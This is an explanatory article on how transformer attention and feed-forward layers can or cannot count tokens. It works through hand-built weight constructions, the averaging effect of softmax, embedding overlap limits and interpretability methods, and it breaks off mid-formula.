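# How attention and feed-forward layers help or hinder counting in language models

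## How a transformer block could count

A large language model is a neural network that receives a piece of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Most such models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block has two working parts: an attention layer, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which applies the same small neural network to each position separately. (Papers often call the feed-forward layer the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron.)

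Counting needs both attention and the feed-forward layer. The items to count lie at different positions, and only attention can combine information across positions. The model must then turn that information into a specific number, such as "7" rather than "6" or "8". The feed-forward layer does much of this second step because of how attention computes its output.

### One block, step by step

The model receives text as a sequence of n tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters. It stores an embedding, a vector of d numbers, for each of the T distinct tokens, and first looks up the embedding of each token in the text. Most models also use a position signal to mark each token's place in the sequence.

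From then on, every position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this way of describing transformers.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For position i, a head multiplies the running vector by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at all available positions j by another to get keys. The dot product of the query with key j, divided by a constant, is the attention score sᵢⱼ. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total:

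aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

These weights are positive and sum to one. Another learned matrix turns each position's vector into a value vector vⱼ, and the head's output is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The block adds the outputs of all heads to the residual stream. In models that generate text, a causal mask restricts j to positions up to and including i.

The feed-forward layer takes the updated vector x at one position and nothing from any other. Each of its p hidden neurons forms the dot product of x with its own input weights kᵤ, adds a constant bᵤ, replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU function, a common choice), and scales its own output vector wᵤ by what remains:

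FF(x) = Σᵤ max(0, x·kᵤ + bᵤ) wᵤ

This sum also goes into the residual stream. Current models normalise the vector before each of the two layers. Layer normalisation, the older operation, subtracts the mean of the d numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the numbers.

After the last block, a final matrix called the output head turns the last position's vector into a score for each vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that each token's score is a sum of contributions from every attention head, every feed-forward layer and the original embedding, because the blocks build the vector by addition. So the middle layers can add a lot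 to the score of the correct answer, "7", and the model will still answer "8" if a late layer adds enough to the score of "8".

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but what they do in ordinary text was an open question for some years. An influential early answer, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), treated them as memories. In this view, a neuron's input weights are a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model, and annotators examined the passages that activated each one most. They found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as passages that end in a time range. The link from values to next tokens was much weaker. In the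 upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of its key's best example in at most 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance but far too low for a lookup table. Hundreds of neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. The memory view is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these neurons are nearly as interpretable as the features that researchers extract by training a separate network on a model's internal vectors.

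A neuron can act as a detector for counting by switching on when some quantity in x passes a threshold and adding support for a larger number. Several such neurons with different thresholds can together convert a continuous quantity into a count.

### Five tasks under one name

Papers use "counting" for tasks with quite different demands. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) studies the histogram task, and *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies the query count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) asks chat models for the length of a list, and distinguishes this from the well-known puzzle about the letters in "strawberry". *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text.

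| Task | Required output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | For each position, how often its token occurs in the whole sequence | A B D D B B → 1 3 2 2 3 3 |
| Query count | How often the last token occurs in the sequence | a a b b a c c d a → 4 |
| Length of a list | The number of items, whatever they are | [the, quick, brown, fox] → 4 |
| Letters in a word | How often a letter occurs inside one word | r in "strawberry" → 3 |
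| Characters in a line | The number of characters so far in the line | "the quick" → 9 |

The histogram task and the query count both require the model to compare tokens and find the equal ones. The histogram task requires a count at every position, so it needs attention without a causal mask to let early positions attend to later tokens. The query count is needed only at the last position, which can attend to the whole sequence even with a causal mask.

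To find the length of a list, a model has to recognise each word as one more item or count the separators. It doesn't need to match equal items, and the words may all be different. For counting letters in a word, the obstacle is in the input. "Strawberry" may arrive as one or two tokens, in which case no position holds an "r" that attention could pick out, and the model has to rely on what it learned about how those tokens are spelled. Counting characters in a line requires adding up token lengths rather than counting tokens, because a nine-character token must add nine and a comma one. Because the tasks differ in these ways, a result on one is weak evidence about another until it is tested there.

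### Why attention loses the number

A transformer block with no position signal cannot distinguish a list of one A from a list of ten As if the text has no other tokens. With one A, the only score gets weight 1, and the attention head outputs v, the value vector of A. With ten As, all ten scores equal the same number s, so each weight is exp(s) / (10·exp(s)) = 1/10, and the output is 10 × (1/10) × v = v. The residual connection adds the embedding of A in both cases, so the feed-forward layer receives the same vector and produces the same output, whatever its weights.

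With two kinds of token the head retains something, but not the counts. Let a list hold a copies of A and b copies of B, with value vectors v and w, and let α and β be the exponentiated scores that a given position assigns to them. Its output is

(aα·v + bβ·w) / (aα + bβ)

Dividing top and bottom by b leaves an expression in which a and b appear only as the ratio a/b. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) uses this step to prove that a transformer with neither a position signal nor a causal mask cannot count, because it gives the digit strings "10" and "1100" identical internal vectors. Adding more blocks does not help. After the first block, all copies of A still share one vector and all copies of B another, so the same calculation applies to every later block. Yehudai and colleagues explain more simply that writing any list out twice doubles every count but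 leaves every average the same. A model of this kind could still report what fraction of the list is A.

Attention that finds the matching tokens perfectly makes counting harder. If a head gives all its weight to the c copies of a token, each copy gets 1/c, and the total is 1 whatever c is. Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) made this argument in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* and tested it on coloured grids, where each cell is a token and the model must output how many cells share its colour. They trained one-block models on grids of up to 6×6 cells. The standard block reached between 25% and 32% accuracy on grids from 6×6 to 20×20. A block without softmax or layer normalisation scored 100% on those grids and on larger ones up to 100×100. Its head had learned a constant weight of about 0.23 for every cell of the same colour, so the sum grew in proportion to the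 count.

That comparison changes more than the softmax, since the successful model also had a single linear layer in place of the usual feed-forward network. In a further run that better isolates layer normalisation, Ouellette and colleagues kept softmax off and restored normalisation around attention only. Accuracy stayed at 99.97% on 6×6 grids but fell to 46% on 12×12. Normalisation divides out a vector's overall size, so it erases a count stored only as size. A count survives if it changes one component while others stay fixed, because this also changes the vector's direction, which normalisation preserves. Yehudai and colleagues can therefore leave normalisation out of their proofs, since suitable weights make it harmless, although training is not guaranteed to find those weights.

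### What can restore it

Softmax yields proportions, so counting requires a known quantity to compare them with. A start token, a special token placed before the text, can serve as this reference. Suppose its score equals that of each matching token and all other scores are so low that their weights are negligible. With c matching tokens, the start token gets weight 1/(1+c), which is 1/2 for one A and 1/11 for ten. The head's output then encodes the count, because it contains the start token's value vector scaled by this weight.

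A position signal can serve the same purpose. In one construction by Yehudai and colleagues, the last position carries a tag that no other position has. The last token spreads its attention evenly over the c copies of itself, including the tagged one, so the tag arrives with weight 1/c. The feed-forward layer must then compute the reciprocal to recover c. This gets harder as counts grow, because 1/1 and 1/2 are 0.5 apart, whereas 1/10 and 1/11 differ by less than 0.01.

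If every sequence has the same length n, counting requires no extra token. A head that spreads its weight evenly across the sequence outputs c/n for a token that appears c times, and the feed-forward layer can recover c by storing the factor n in its weights. This method fails when lengths vary, as they did in the coloured grids. Behrens and colleagues distinguish two ways that attention and feed-forward layers can count together. In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens pair by pair, and the feed-forward layer extracts the count from one direction. In inventory-based counting, attention pools all tokens, and a feed-forward layer with a neuron for each distinct token extracts the count.

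A causal mask alone does not help a transformer count identical tokens. In a list of ten As, every position still averages copies of the same vector. The mask begins to matter when the first token differs from the rest, because that token's share of the average shrinks as the text grows, so it works as a start token. Barbero and colleagues add that masks and position signals make the internal vectors depend on order. Since the count is the same for every reordering, the model must learn from examples that order is irrelevant. This last claim is an argument about learning and is not part of their proof.

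Deployed language models have causal masks, and most also have position signals and start tokens, so the impossibility proof does not apply to them as it stands. Researchers can still use the averaging argument as a reason to look inside these models for a reference quantity and a component that converts a proportion into a number.

### Tools for looking inside a trained model

Four methods account for most of what researchers know about counts inside trained models.

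- A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict a quantity, here the count, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy shows that the count is present, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, not that the model uses it; nor does failure prove absence, since *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes structure that non-linear probes recover better than linear ones.
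- The logit lens applies the output head to an intermediate layer (after the final normalisation, in the version that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes) to see which token the model would predict there. It can locate the layer at which a right digit gives way to a wrong one, but it can miss a count stored in a form the output head does not pick up, and *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) notes that it is brittle in some models, for which a learned correction, the tuned lens, exists.
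- Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run into another, say from a list of seven items into a list of five, and measures the change in the output. A shift towards "7" shows that the vector has a causal effect, but patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on several places together.
- Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. A drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on the component in that setting, but later layers sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect that Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair, and zeros can push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

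Many counting studies rely on probes, which can find information that a model does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes on a toy transformer decoded their target well, but changing the vector along the probes' directions did not change the output as it should. Probes with a penalty on large weights did much better when the researchers used such interventions to choose the size of the penalty. Patching can also miss mechanisms. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) worked out which interactions it can miss in idealised networks. For one simple type of connection and interactions up to the third degree, single-site patching missed 30% of the dimensions of the space of candidate mechanisms with two sites, and 71% with five. Agreement between a probe and an intervention is therefore much stronger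 evidence than either result alone.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove that a given architecture can count by constructing its weights by hand, and impossibility proofs establish when it cannot. Both kinds of result depend on stated assumptions about masks, position signals and numerical precision, and neither shows what a model will learn in training. To find that out, researchers train small models from scratch, often with a single block. Behrens and colleagues, for example, use 32 distinct tokens and sequences of ten, which is small enough to inspect every attention weight and vary d and p one step at a time.

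Studies of large models instead examine networks that learned to count as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers use the methods above in place of full inspection, so the evidence is less direct. For example, Ait Hou and colleagues could usually recover a list's true length with a probe when the model's answer was wrong, but they do not take this as proof that the output head uses the same directions as the probe. The models in these studies date mostly from 2024 and 2025 and are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates are out of date. The mechanisms found in them may be less dated, since the softmax average is part of the architecture and does not depend on any one model's training.

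## Two ways to divide the work, shown with hand-built weights

Behrens and colleagues prove that relation-based and inventory-based counting both work by writing out every weight of a small model by hand.

Their model is simpler than the block described above. It has a single attention head whose value vectors are the token embeddings themselves, and no position signal, causal mask or normalisation. At position i it computes

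x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xᵢ is the embedding of the token at i, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j, and the first xᵢ comes from the residual connection. The feed-forward layer passes x′ᵢ through p hidden neurons and turns their values directly into one score for each possible count from 1 to n. The count with the highest score is the answer.

The constructions need d ≥ T so that every token can have an embedding of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The dot product of a weighted sum of these embeddings with the embedding of B is then exactly B's total weight in the sum.

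The arithmetic can be followed in a small example with four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose embeddings are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). The sequence is A B D D B B, so T = 4 and n = 6, and the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3.

### Comparing tokens in the attention layer

By Proposition 4.1 of the paper, a model with a start token can reach perfect accuracy on the histogram task with a single hidden neuron if d ≥ T. The arithmetic is easiest without softmax, when the attention weights are the raw dot products between embeddings.

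The start token's embedding is the sum of all the other tokens' embeddings, here (1,1,1,1), so its dot product with any of them is 1. Each of those embeddings has dot product 1 with itself and 0 with the others. At each position, attention therefore adds only the start token's embedding and one copy of the current token's embedding for each time that token occurs. The residual connection adds one more copy of the token's embedding. For a token that occurs c times, the result is the start token's embedding plus c + 1 times the token's own.

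The hidden neuron takes the start token's embedding as its input weights, so it adds up the four components. The start token contributes T and the copies contribute c + 1.

| Position | Vector after attention | Projection, T + c + 1 | After a bias of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| D | (1, 1, 1, 4) | 7 | 2 |
| B | (1, 5, 1, 1) | 8 | 3 |

The bias in the last column is −(T + 1). The paper's appendix lists −T, which makes the result one more than the count. This is harmless because the output layer can correct for a constant shift.

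That output layer still has to choose among n counts using one number, the neuron's value y. It can only give each count k a score that is linear in y, so the score for 3 can't peak at y = 3, but it only has to be higher than the other scores there. Apart from terms common to all counts, the paper's weights give count k the score k·y − k²/2. At y = 3, the scores for k from 1 to 6 are 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4, 2.5 and 0, so the layer picks 3. The highest-scoring count changes from one to the next when y is exactly halfway between them.

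In this design, the attention layer does all the comparing. The neuron has the same value for three Bs as for three Ds, so a larger alphabet needs no more neurons, although it does need more embedding dimensions.

The start token is in fact a passenger in the softmax-free version. It adds the same 4 at every position, and without it the projections would be 2, 3 and 4, which identify the counts just as well. Proposition 4.2 covers models without a start token, and proves the result with a different set of weights. Here every embedding contains a shared counting direction, again the sum of the four original vectors, so that A becomes (2,1,1,1) and B becomes (1,2,1,1). Matching tokens now have dot product T + 3 = 7 and different tokens T + 2 = 6. The neuron reads the shared direction, scaled so that every token contributes exactly 1 for each unit of attention weight. At a position holding B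 it receives 3 × 7 from the Bs, 3 × 6 from the other tokens and 1 from the residual connection, 40 in all. At D it receives 39 and at A 38. In general the total is

c + 1 + n(T + 2)

and a bias of −(1 + n(T + 2)), here −37, leaves the count.

This second set of weights works for only one sequence length, because its bias contains n. If a C is added to the end of the sequence and the bias stays at −37, the neuron's value at B rises from 3 to 9, because the extra token adds another 6. In the first set, which uses the start token, non-matching tokens have weight zero, so their number makes no difference.

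### What changes with softmax

Language models do use softmax, and with it the start token becomes essential to the one-neuron method. The embeddings and scores can stay as they were in the first construction: 1 for the start token and for each match, 0 for everything else. Softmax turns these into weights proportional to e ≈ 2.718 and 1. The weight on the start token is therefore

a = e / ((c + 1)e + n − c)

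with n counting only the ordinary tokens. In the example a is 0.260 at A, 0.224 at D and 0.196 at B. It falls as the count rises because more matches compete for the same total. With a bias of −1, the hidden neuron's value is (T − 1)a + 1, which is 1.78 for a count of 1, 1.67 for 2 and 1.59 for 3. The values now run downwards and in uneven steps, but each count still has its own, and the output layer can place its boundaries between them.

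The start token's weight a also depends on the length n. When a token occurs once among twelve, a is 0.165, which at length six would fall between the values for counts of 4 and 5. Multiplying all the scores by a large factor mostly fixes this, because non-matching tokens then receive almost no weight and a approaches 1/(c + 1) at any length. Behrens and colleagues use such sharpened scores in a later construction for small embeddings, where the start token also has its own coordinate and the neuron reads the start token's weight directly.

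Without the start token, the one-neuron method fails under softmax attention. The task treats all tokens alike, so a neuron that serves all of them should read a direction in which they all have the same component, say r. After attention that component is Σⱼ aᵢⱼ r = r, because the weights sum to one, so it doesn't depend on the count. At a position holding B, softmax attention produces a mixture of 0.090 A, 0.731 B and 0.179 D; at A the mixture is 0.352 A, 0.389 B and 0.259 D. Both mixtures add up to 1, and the residual connection brings the neuron's total to 2 at every position in every sequence. If the neuron read a direction in which the tokens had different components, its value would vary with the identity of the other tokens as well as with the count.

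This is an argument from symmetry, and the paper does not prove that every setting of the weights with p = 1 fails. The argument fits the experiments, in which models of this type failed to learn the task with one hidden neuron. However, the 0.731 at B does depend on the count, and a feed-forward layer that can read B separately from A and D can use it.

### Keeping an inventory in the feed-forward layer

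Inventory-based counting takes the comparison out of attention altogether. In the construction for Proposition 4.3, every position gives every position the same weight, 1/n, whatever tokens they hold. Attention then delivers the same vector everywhere, the average of the sequence:

(1/6, 3/6, 0, 2/6)

This vector holds the share of every token, each in its own component, but doesn't indicate which share belongs to the current token. The residual connection marks it by adding the current token's embedding, which raises that token's component by 1.

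The feed-forward layer has one hidden neuron for each distinct token. The neuron for token t takes the dot product of x′ with the embedding of t, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Position | Vector after attention | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7/6, 3/6, 0, 2/6) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (1/6, 3/6, 0, 8/6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 |
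| B | (1/6, 9/6, 0, 2/6) | 0 | 3/6 | 0 | 0 |

For the current token, the subtraction cancels the 1 from the residual connection and leaves the share c/n. For any other token, the value is only a share, which cannot exceed 1, so the subtraction brings it to zero or below and the neuron stays off. Only one neuron is on at a time, so all of them can have the same output weights. The output layer converts 3/6 into "3" as it converted the single neuron's value before.

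This construction requires p ≥ T. Each neuron's input weights are the embedding of one token, so the layer has to store the whole alphabet, including C, which does not occur in this sequence. But attention does not need to tell tokens apart. Proposition 4.3 holds even for models whose attention weights are a fixed table of numbers for pairs of positions. It holds with or without softmax, because a softmax over equal entries gives 1/n anyway.

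The appendix extends the method to ordinary dot-product attention with softmax and no start token, the case in which one neuron was not enough. The neurons and biases are the same. Attention now favours matching tokens, so the active neuron's value is no longer c/n but

y = ce / (ce + n − c)

which gives 0.352 for A, 0.576 for D and 0.731 for B. Solving for the count gives c = ny / (e − (e − 1)y), and 0.731 does return 3. The output layer cannot compute that fraction, since it is linear in y. It doesn't have to, because for a fixed n only n different values of y can occur, and boundaries between them will do.

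### The same designs for the query count

Yehudai and colleagues independently studied the query count at about the same time and arrived at two constructions, Histogram and CountAttend, that divide the work in the same way.

Histogram is an inventory. It is easiest to describe with two attention heads, both at the last position, which in the example holds B. The first head has a query matrix of zero, so all its scores are equal and its output u is the average of the sequence, (1/6, 3/6, 0, 2/6). The second head copies the last token's embedding. Its scores for matching tokens are so high that all the weight falls on the three Bs, so its output v is (0,1,0,0). Hidden neuron t then computes

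max(0, n·uₜ − M(1 − vₜ))

where M is a large constant. With M = 6, neuron B has the value 3 − 0 = 3, while A, C and D come to 1 − 6, 0 − 6 and 2 − 6 and stay off. The term with M does the job that the bias of −1 does for Behrens and colleagues, and the factor n once more limits the weights to one sequence length.

A single head is enough if half of the coordinates hold the average and the other half keep the current token, which reaches the feed-forward layer through the residual connection. This is why the theorem requires d > 2T, with d hidden neurons. Behrens and colleagues need only d ≥ T because they let the average and the current token share coordinates. Both versions require orthogonal token embeddings. With fewer dimensions than tokens, embeddings overlap and part of one token's count is added to another's.

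CountAttend is relation-based and works for any d and T. It is the construction mentioned earlier in which the last position carries a tag. The tag is one coordinate of the position signal, and after attention its value is near 1/c, which is 1/3 in the example.

The scores have to be high enough for the non-matching tokens not to spoil this value. The construction multiplies the dot products between embeddings by a factor s. If J is the largest dot product between two different tokens, then

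s ≥ log(2n) / (1 − J)

guarantees that all the non-matching tokens together weigh less than half as much as one match. For the example J = 0 and the minimum is log 12, about 2.5. Each non-matching token then has a twelfth of the weight of a B, the three of them add up to a quarter, and the coordinate arrives as 1/3.25 = 0.308. Its inverse, 3.25, still rounds to 3. With s = 1 the value would be 0.244, whose inverse rounds to 4.

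The feed-forward layer computes the inverse with four hidden neurons for each possible count k. Let a = 1/(k + ½), b = 1/(k − ½), and let ε be a very small number. The four neurons form

(k/ε) · [max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − a − ε) − max(0, x − b) + max(0, x − b − ε)]

As x increases, this function stays at zero until a, rises to k within a distance ε, stays at k until b, and then falls back to zero. For k = 3, the plateau runs from 0.286 to 0.4, which includes 0.308, so these four neurons together output 3 and the other groups output 0. A layer that covers counts up to n needs 4n neurons, and this growth is the construction's main drawback.

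CountAttend combines softmax with a single reading direction and no start token, which the symmetry argument seemed to rule out. It works because only the last token carries its position tag. The query count task is to count occurrences of that token, so the tagged token always counts as a match. In the histogram task, the tagged token doesn't always match the token being counted. The first A in the example gives almost no weight to the final B, so the tag doesn't reach it, and an A that occurs once would look the same as an A that occurs twice.

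### The count as a reciprocal

A start token removes this restriction because every position can attend to it. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the histogram task and RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. In RASP, attention selects a set of positions and averages their values. If the text has a start token, one head is enough for the histogram task. The head selects the start token along with every copy of the token being counted, and the count can be computed from the start token's share of the average, which shrinks as the number of copies grows.

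Without a start token, their solution uses a second head. The first head attends to all matches and always to one fixed position, such as the first. The second head checks whether that position is itself a match. For B in the example, the first head spreads its weight over three Bs and the opening A, so the signal from the first position is 1/4, which means three other tokens were selected. The second head finds no match at the first position, so the count is 3. For A, the first head selects only the first position, so the signal is 1, which means no other tokens were selected. The second head finds a match there, so the count is 1.

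A RASP program proves that a certain number of heads is enough for a task, but fewer may also work. When Weiss and colleagues trained models on the histogram task without a start token, models with two heads averaged 99.9% accuracy and those with one head reached 91.9%. One head may do this well because a wide enough feed-forward layer can keep an inventory instead, as the constructions by Behrens and colleagues show.

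*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights and splits this counting operation between two layers. An attention layer selects the c matches and the start token but passes on only the start token's value, which gives x = 1/(1 + c). The next feed-forward layer recovers the count by computing c = 1/x − 1.

These reciprocals crowd together as counts grow: they are 0.5 and 0.333 for counts of 1 and 2, but 0.1 and 0.091 for 9 and 10. The gap between c and c + 1 is

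1 / ((c + 1)(c + 2))

so it shrinks roughly with the square of the count. Sums do not behave like this: without softmax, one more B always raised the neuron's value by 1. An inventory with uniform attention lies in between. Its steps are equal, at 1/n, so a count of 10 is as easy to tell from 9 as 2 is from 1, but all the steps get smaller as the sequence gets longer.

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, give a geometric description of the difference. They count the spaces in a text with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer, using a special token at the end of the text as the reference. Without softmax, each space moves the attention output by the same step along a straight line that has no end. With softmax, the output moves from the special token's embedding towards the embedding of a space and can never pass it. After c spaces,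 in a text that contains nothing else, it has covered a fraction

c / (c + γ)

of the distance, where γ is the attention weight of the special token relative to one space. The case of equal scores is γ = 1, and the fraction is then 1 − 1/(1 + c).

The start token's attention score therefore determines how high the count can go before the gaps between neighboring counts become small. If this reference token weighs ten times as much as a match (γ = 10), the gap between counts of 9 and 10 grows from 0.009 to 0.026, while the gap between 1 and 2 falls from 0.167 to 0.076. With γ = 100, the two gaps are nearly equal, but both are below 0.01.

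How much the crowding matters depends on the form of the answer. A model that must output the count as a number has to stretch the small gaps back to a full unit. Shaffy and colleagues show that a model with one score for each possible count only needs the values to stay in order, which they do because softmax shrinks the gaps between counts without reordering them. Their output weights are a version of the ones that turned y = 3 into "3". If t is the observed fraction and tₖ the fraction that belongs to count k, each count gets the score 2tₖt − tₖ², which is highest for the tₖ nearest to t. The correct count's lead over its neighbour is the square of the gap between their fractions. At γ = 1 this lead is 0.028 between counts of 1 and 2 but 0.00008 between 9 and 10, so at some point limited numerical precision will make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

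This also explains why Behrens and colleagues need one hidden neuron where Yehudai and colleagues need 4n, although both read the count from a diluted signal. CountAttend has to produce the number itself inside the feed-forward layer, which requires an inversion. The model of Behrens and colleagues doesn't need the inversion, because its output layer uses n scores to sort the values into counts. A language model that answers with a digit is closer to the Behrens model, since its output head scores every number token separately. It would need the inversion if a later layer had to calculate with the count, for example to subtract one count from another.

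## How large the embedding, the feed-forward layer and the weights must be

Most of these constructions give every token an embedding at right angles to all the others, which requires d ≥ T. Language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, or almost eight tokens per dimension.

### Overlapping embeddings

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be mutually orthogonal, so if d < T, some embeddings overlap, meaning that their dot product is non-zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the standard terms for this situation. A network with more features than dimensions stores them in superposition, as almost-orthogonal directions, and has to tolerate the resulting noise, called interference.

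When a model counts, interference adds part of one token's count to another's. Suppose three tokens share a plane, with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, 0.87). Each pair has a dot product of 0.5 or −0.5. If attention adds up the embeddings in a list, the projection onto A gives the number of As, plus half the number of Bs, minus half the number of Cs. The list A B B B then gives 2.5, while A A C C gives only 1 even though it has more As.

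The mutual coherence μ of a set of unit-length embeddings is the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring the sign. Here it is 0.5. The Welch bound, a result from 1974, limits how small it can be:

μ ≥ √((T − d) / (d(T − 1)))

For T = 3 and d = 2 the bound is also 0.5, so no other three vectors in a plane do better. The bound is zero at T = d and approaches 1/√d as T grows. For Llama 2 it is 0.0146, and an unlimited vocabulary would raise it only to 0.0156. Once T is several times d, the bound depends almost entirely on d.

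Actual embeddings overlap more than this minimum. Yehudai and colleagues show that the largest overlap between random vectors is at most of order √(log T / d). *Representational Capacity* (2026) uses an overlap of 0.0645 for Llama 2 and estimates that random vectors would supply only about 277 directions at that tolerance. It concludes that training packs the 32,000 embeddings much better than chance.

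### How much overlap a count can absorb

Because a count is a whole number, the value that represents it does not have to be exact. The answer stays correct as long as interference does not push the value past the point where the output layer switches to a neighbouring count. Behrens and colleagues use this tolerance in Proposition 4.4 to calculate how far d can fall below T.

In the inventory with uniform attention, the active neuron's value, multiplied by n, is c plus the overlaps of the n − c other tokens. It lies between c − μ(n − c) and c + μ(n − c). The range for a count of c must not touch the range for c + 1, which requires μ < 1/(2(n − c) − 1). This condition is strictest at c = 1, where it becomes μ < 1/(2n − 3), or 1/17 for a list of ten. Substituting the Welch bound and solving for d gives

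d ≥ T(2n − 3)² / (T − 1 + (2n − 3)²)

For T = 32 and n = 10, the right-hand side is 9,248/320 = 28.9, so the construction needs 29 dimensions, only three fewer than orthogonal embeddings need. The one-neuron method without softmax has practically the same limit on overlap and needs one more dimension for its shared counting direction.

Dot-product attention combined with T hidden neurons tolerates much more. Attention multiplies each non-matching token by its overlap with the current token, and the neuron then multiplies it by the same overlap again. Each such token therefore adds at most μ², and never a negative amount. The counts stay apart if μ² < 1/(n − 1), which allows overlaps of up to 1/3 in a list of ten. The condition on d becomes

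d ≥ T(n − 1) / (T − 1 + n − 1)

which is 288/40 = 7.2 here, so the minimum is 8. The paper's text gives 7, but in seven dimensions the Welch bound is 0.339, slightly more than 1/3.

| Design (T = 32, n = 10) | Hidden neurons | Overlap must stay below | Smallest d from the formula | Figure in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 32 | 0.059 | 29 | 29 |
| Dot-product attention, no softmax | 1 | 0.059 | 30 | 30 |
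| Dot-product attention, no softmax | 32 | 0.333 | 8 | 7 |
| Softmax attention with start token | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

The first three rows assume that some set of embeddings attains the Welch bound. Mathematicians know such sets only for certain combinations of T and d, and none can exist once T reaches d². Behrens and colleagues did not find any for d = 29 or 30. For the third row, they built a working model with 12 dimensions and a coherence of 0.299.

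The same inequalities give limits on list length for Llama 2's dimensions. If its embeddings attained the Welch bound, uniform attention would guarantee correct counts for lists of up to 35 tokens, and dot-product attention with a full inventory would do so for lists of up to about 4,700. At an overlap of 0.0645, the limits drop to 9 and 241. An inventory of the whole vocabulary would also need 32,000 hidden neurons, nearly three times the 11,008 in one of Llama 2 7B's feed-forward layers.

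### Sharper attention

Softmax can suppress interference before it reaches the feed-forward layer. If the model multiplies all scores by a factor s, a token whose overlap with the current token is o gets e^(−s(1−o)) times the weight of a matching token. If s is large enough, this weight is negligible for any overlap below 1.

Proposition 4.5 uses this effect to count with a start token, one hidden neuron and only

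d ≥ ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2

dimensions, where the brackets mean rounding up. The embedding of token number t is t written in binary and scaled to length 1. Two further coordinates set the start token's score and let the neuron read its weight. For T = 32 the formula gives 6 + 2 = 8, where the paper again prints 7. Five binary digits do provide 32 codes, but the construction reserves the all-zero code for the start token, which leaves one too few.

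The sequence length n affects s, although it does not appear in this formula. Binary codes overlap heavily. For example, tokens 30 and 31, with codes 11110 and 11111, have an overlap of 0.894. In a list with one 31 and nine 30s, the nine 30s together must weigh less than one match, or the model could confuse a count of 1 with a count of 2. This requires 9e^(−0.106s) < 1, so s must be at least 21. For a list of 1,000, s must be about 65.

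Behrens and colleagues show that four dimensions are enough for any vocabulary if precision is unlimited. Their token codes lie on an arc in a plane, and the closest pair among 33 tokens has an overlap of 0.9995, which raises s to about 4,800 for a list of ten. With 32,000 tokens, the closest overlap would differ from 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so 32-bit numbers could not distinguish it from 1. Behrens and colleagues coded a four-dimensional model by hand for T = 32 and n = 10, but none of their trained models learned this solution.

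More dimensions greatly reduce the factor s needed for sharp attention. When the largest overlap between embeddings is 0.0645 and n = 1,000, the relation-based CountAttend construction needs an s of only 8.1. Interference between embeddings is therefore a weak explanation for counting errors in a model of Llama 2's size, provided that the model has learned to focus attention on the token it counts. According to Yehudai and colleagues, training may still be hard in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic because s grows with log n and appears in an exponential, which should make gradients grow polynomially with n.

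Proposition 4.5 also covers softmax models with T hidden neurons and no start token, but this part is less well supported. The only proof given is a statement that the construction is analogous. Without a start token, sharp attention gives the matching tokens a total weight close to 1, however many there are. The count is then reflected only in the small weight that goes to other tokens, which also depends on how much those tokens overlap with the current one.

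### Errors that grow with the list

Yehudai and colleagues are more pessimistic about overlapping embeddings because they consider what happens as lists get longer. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns the Histogram construction, which averages the sequence and projects the result onto the current token. If T ≥ 2d, then for any choice of embeddings some list produces an error of at least √n/4.

The proof picks the two tokens that overlap most and fills half the list with each. By the Welch bound their overlap is at least 1/√(2d − 1), so the error is at least

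n / (2√(2d − 1))

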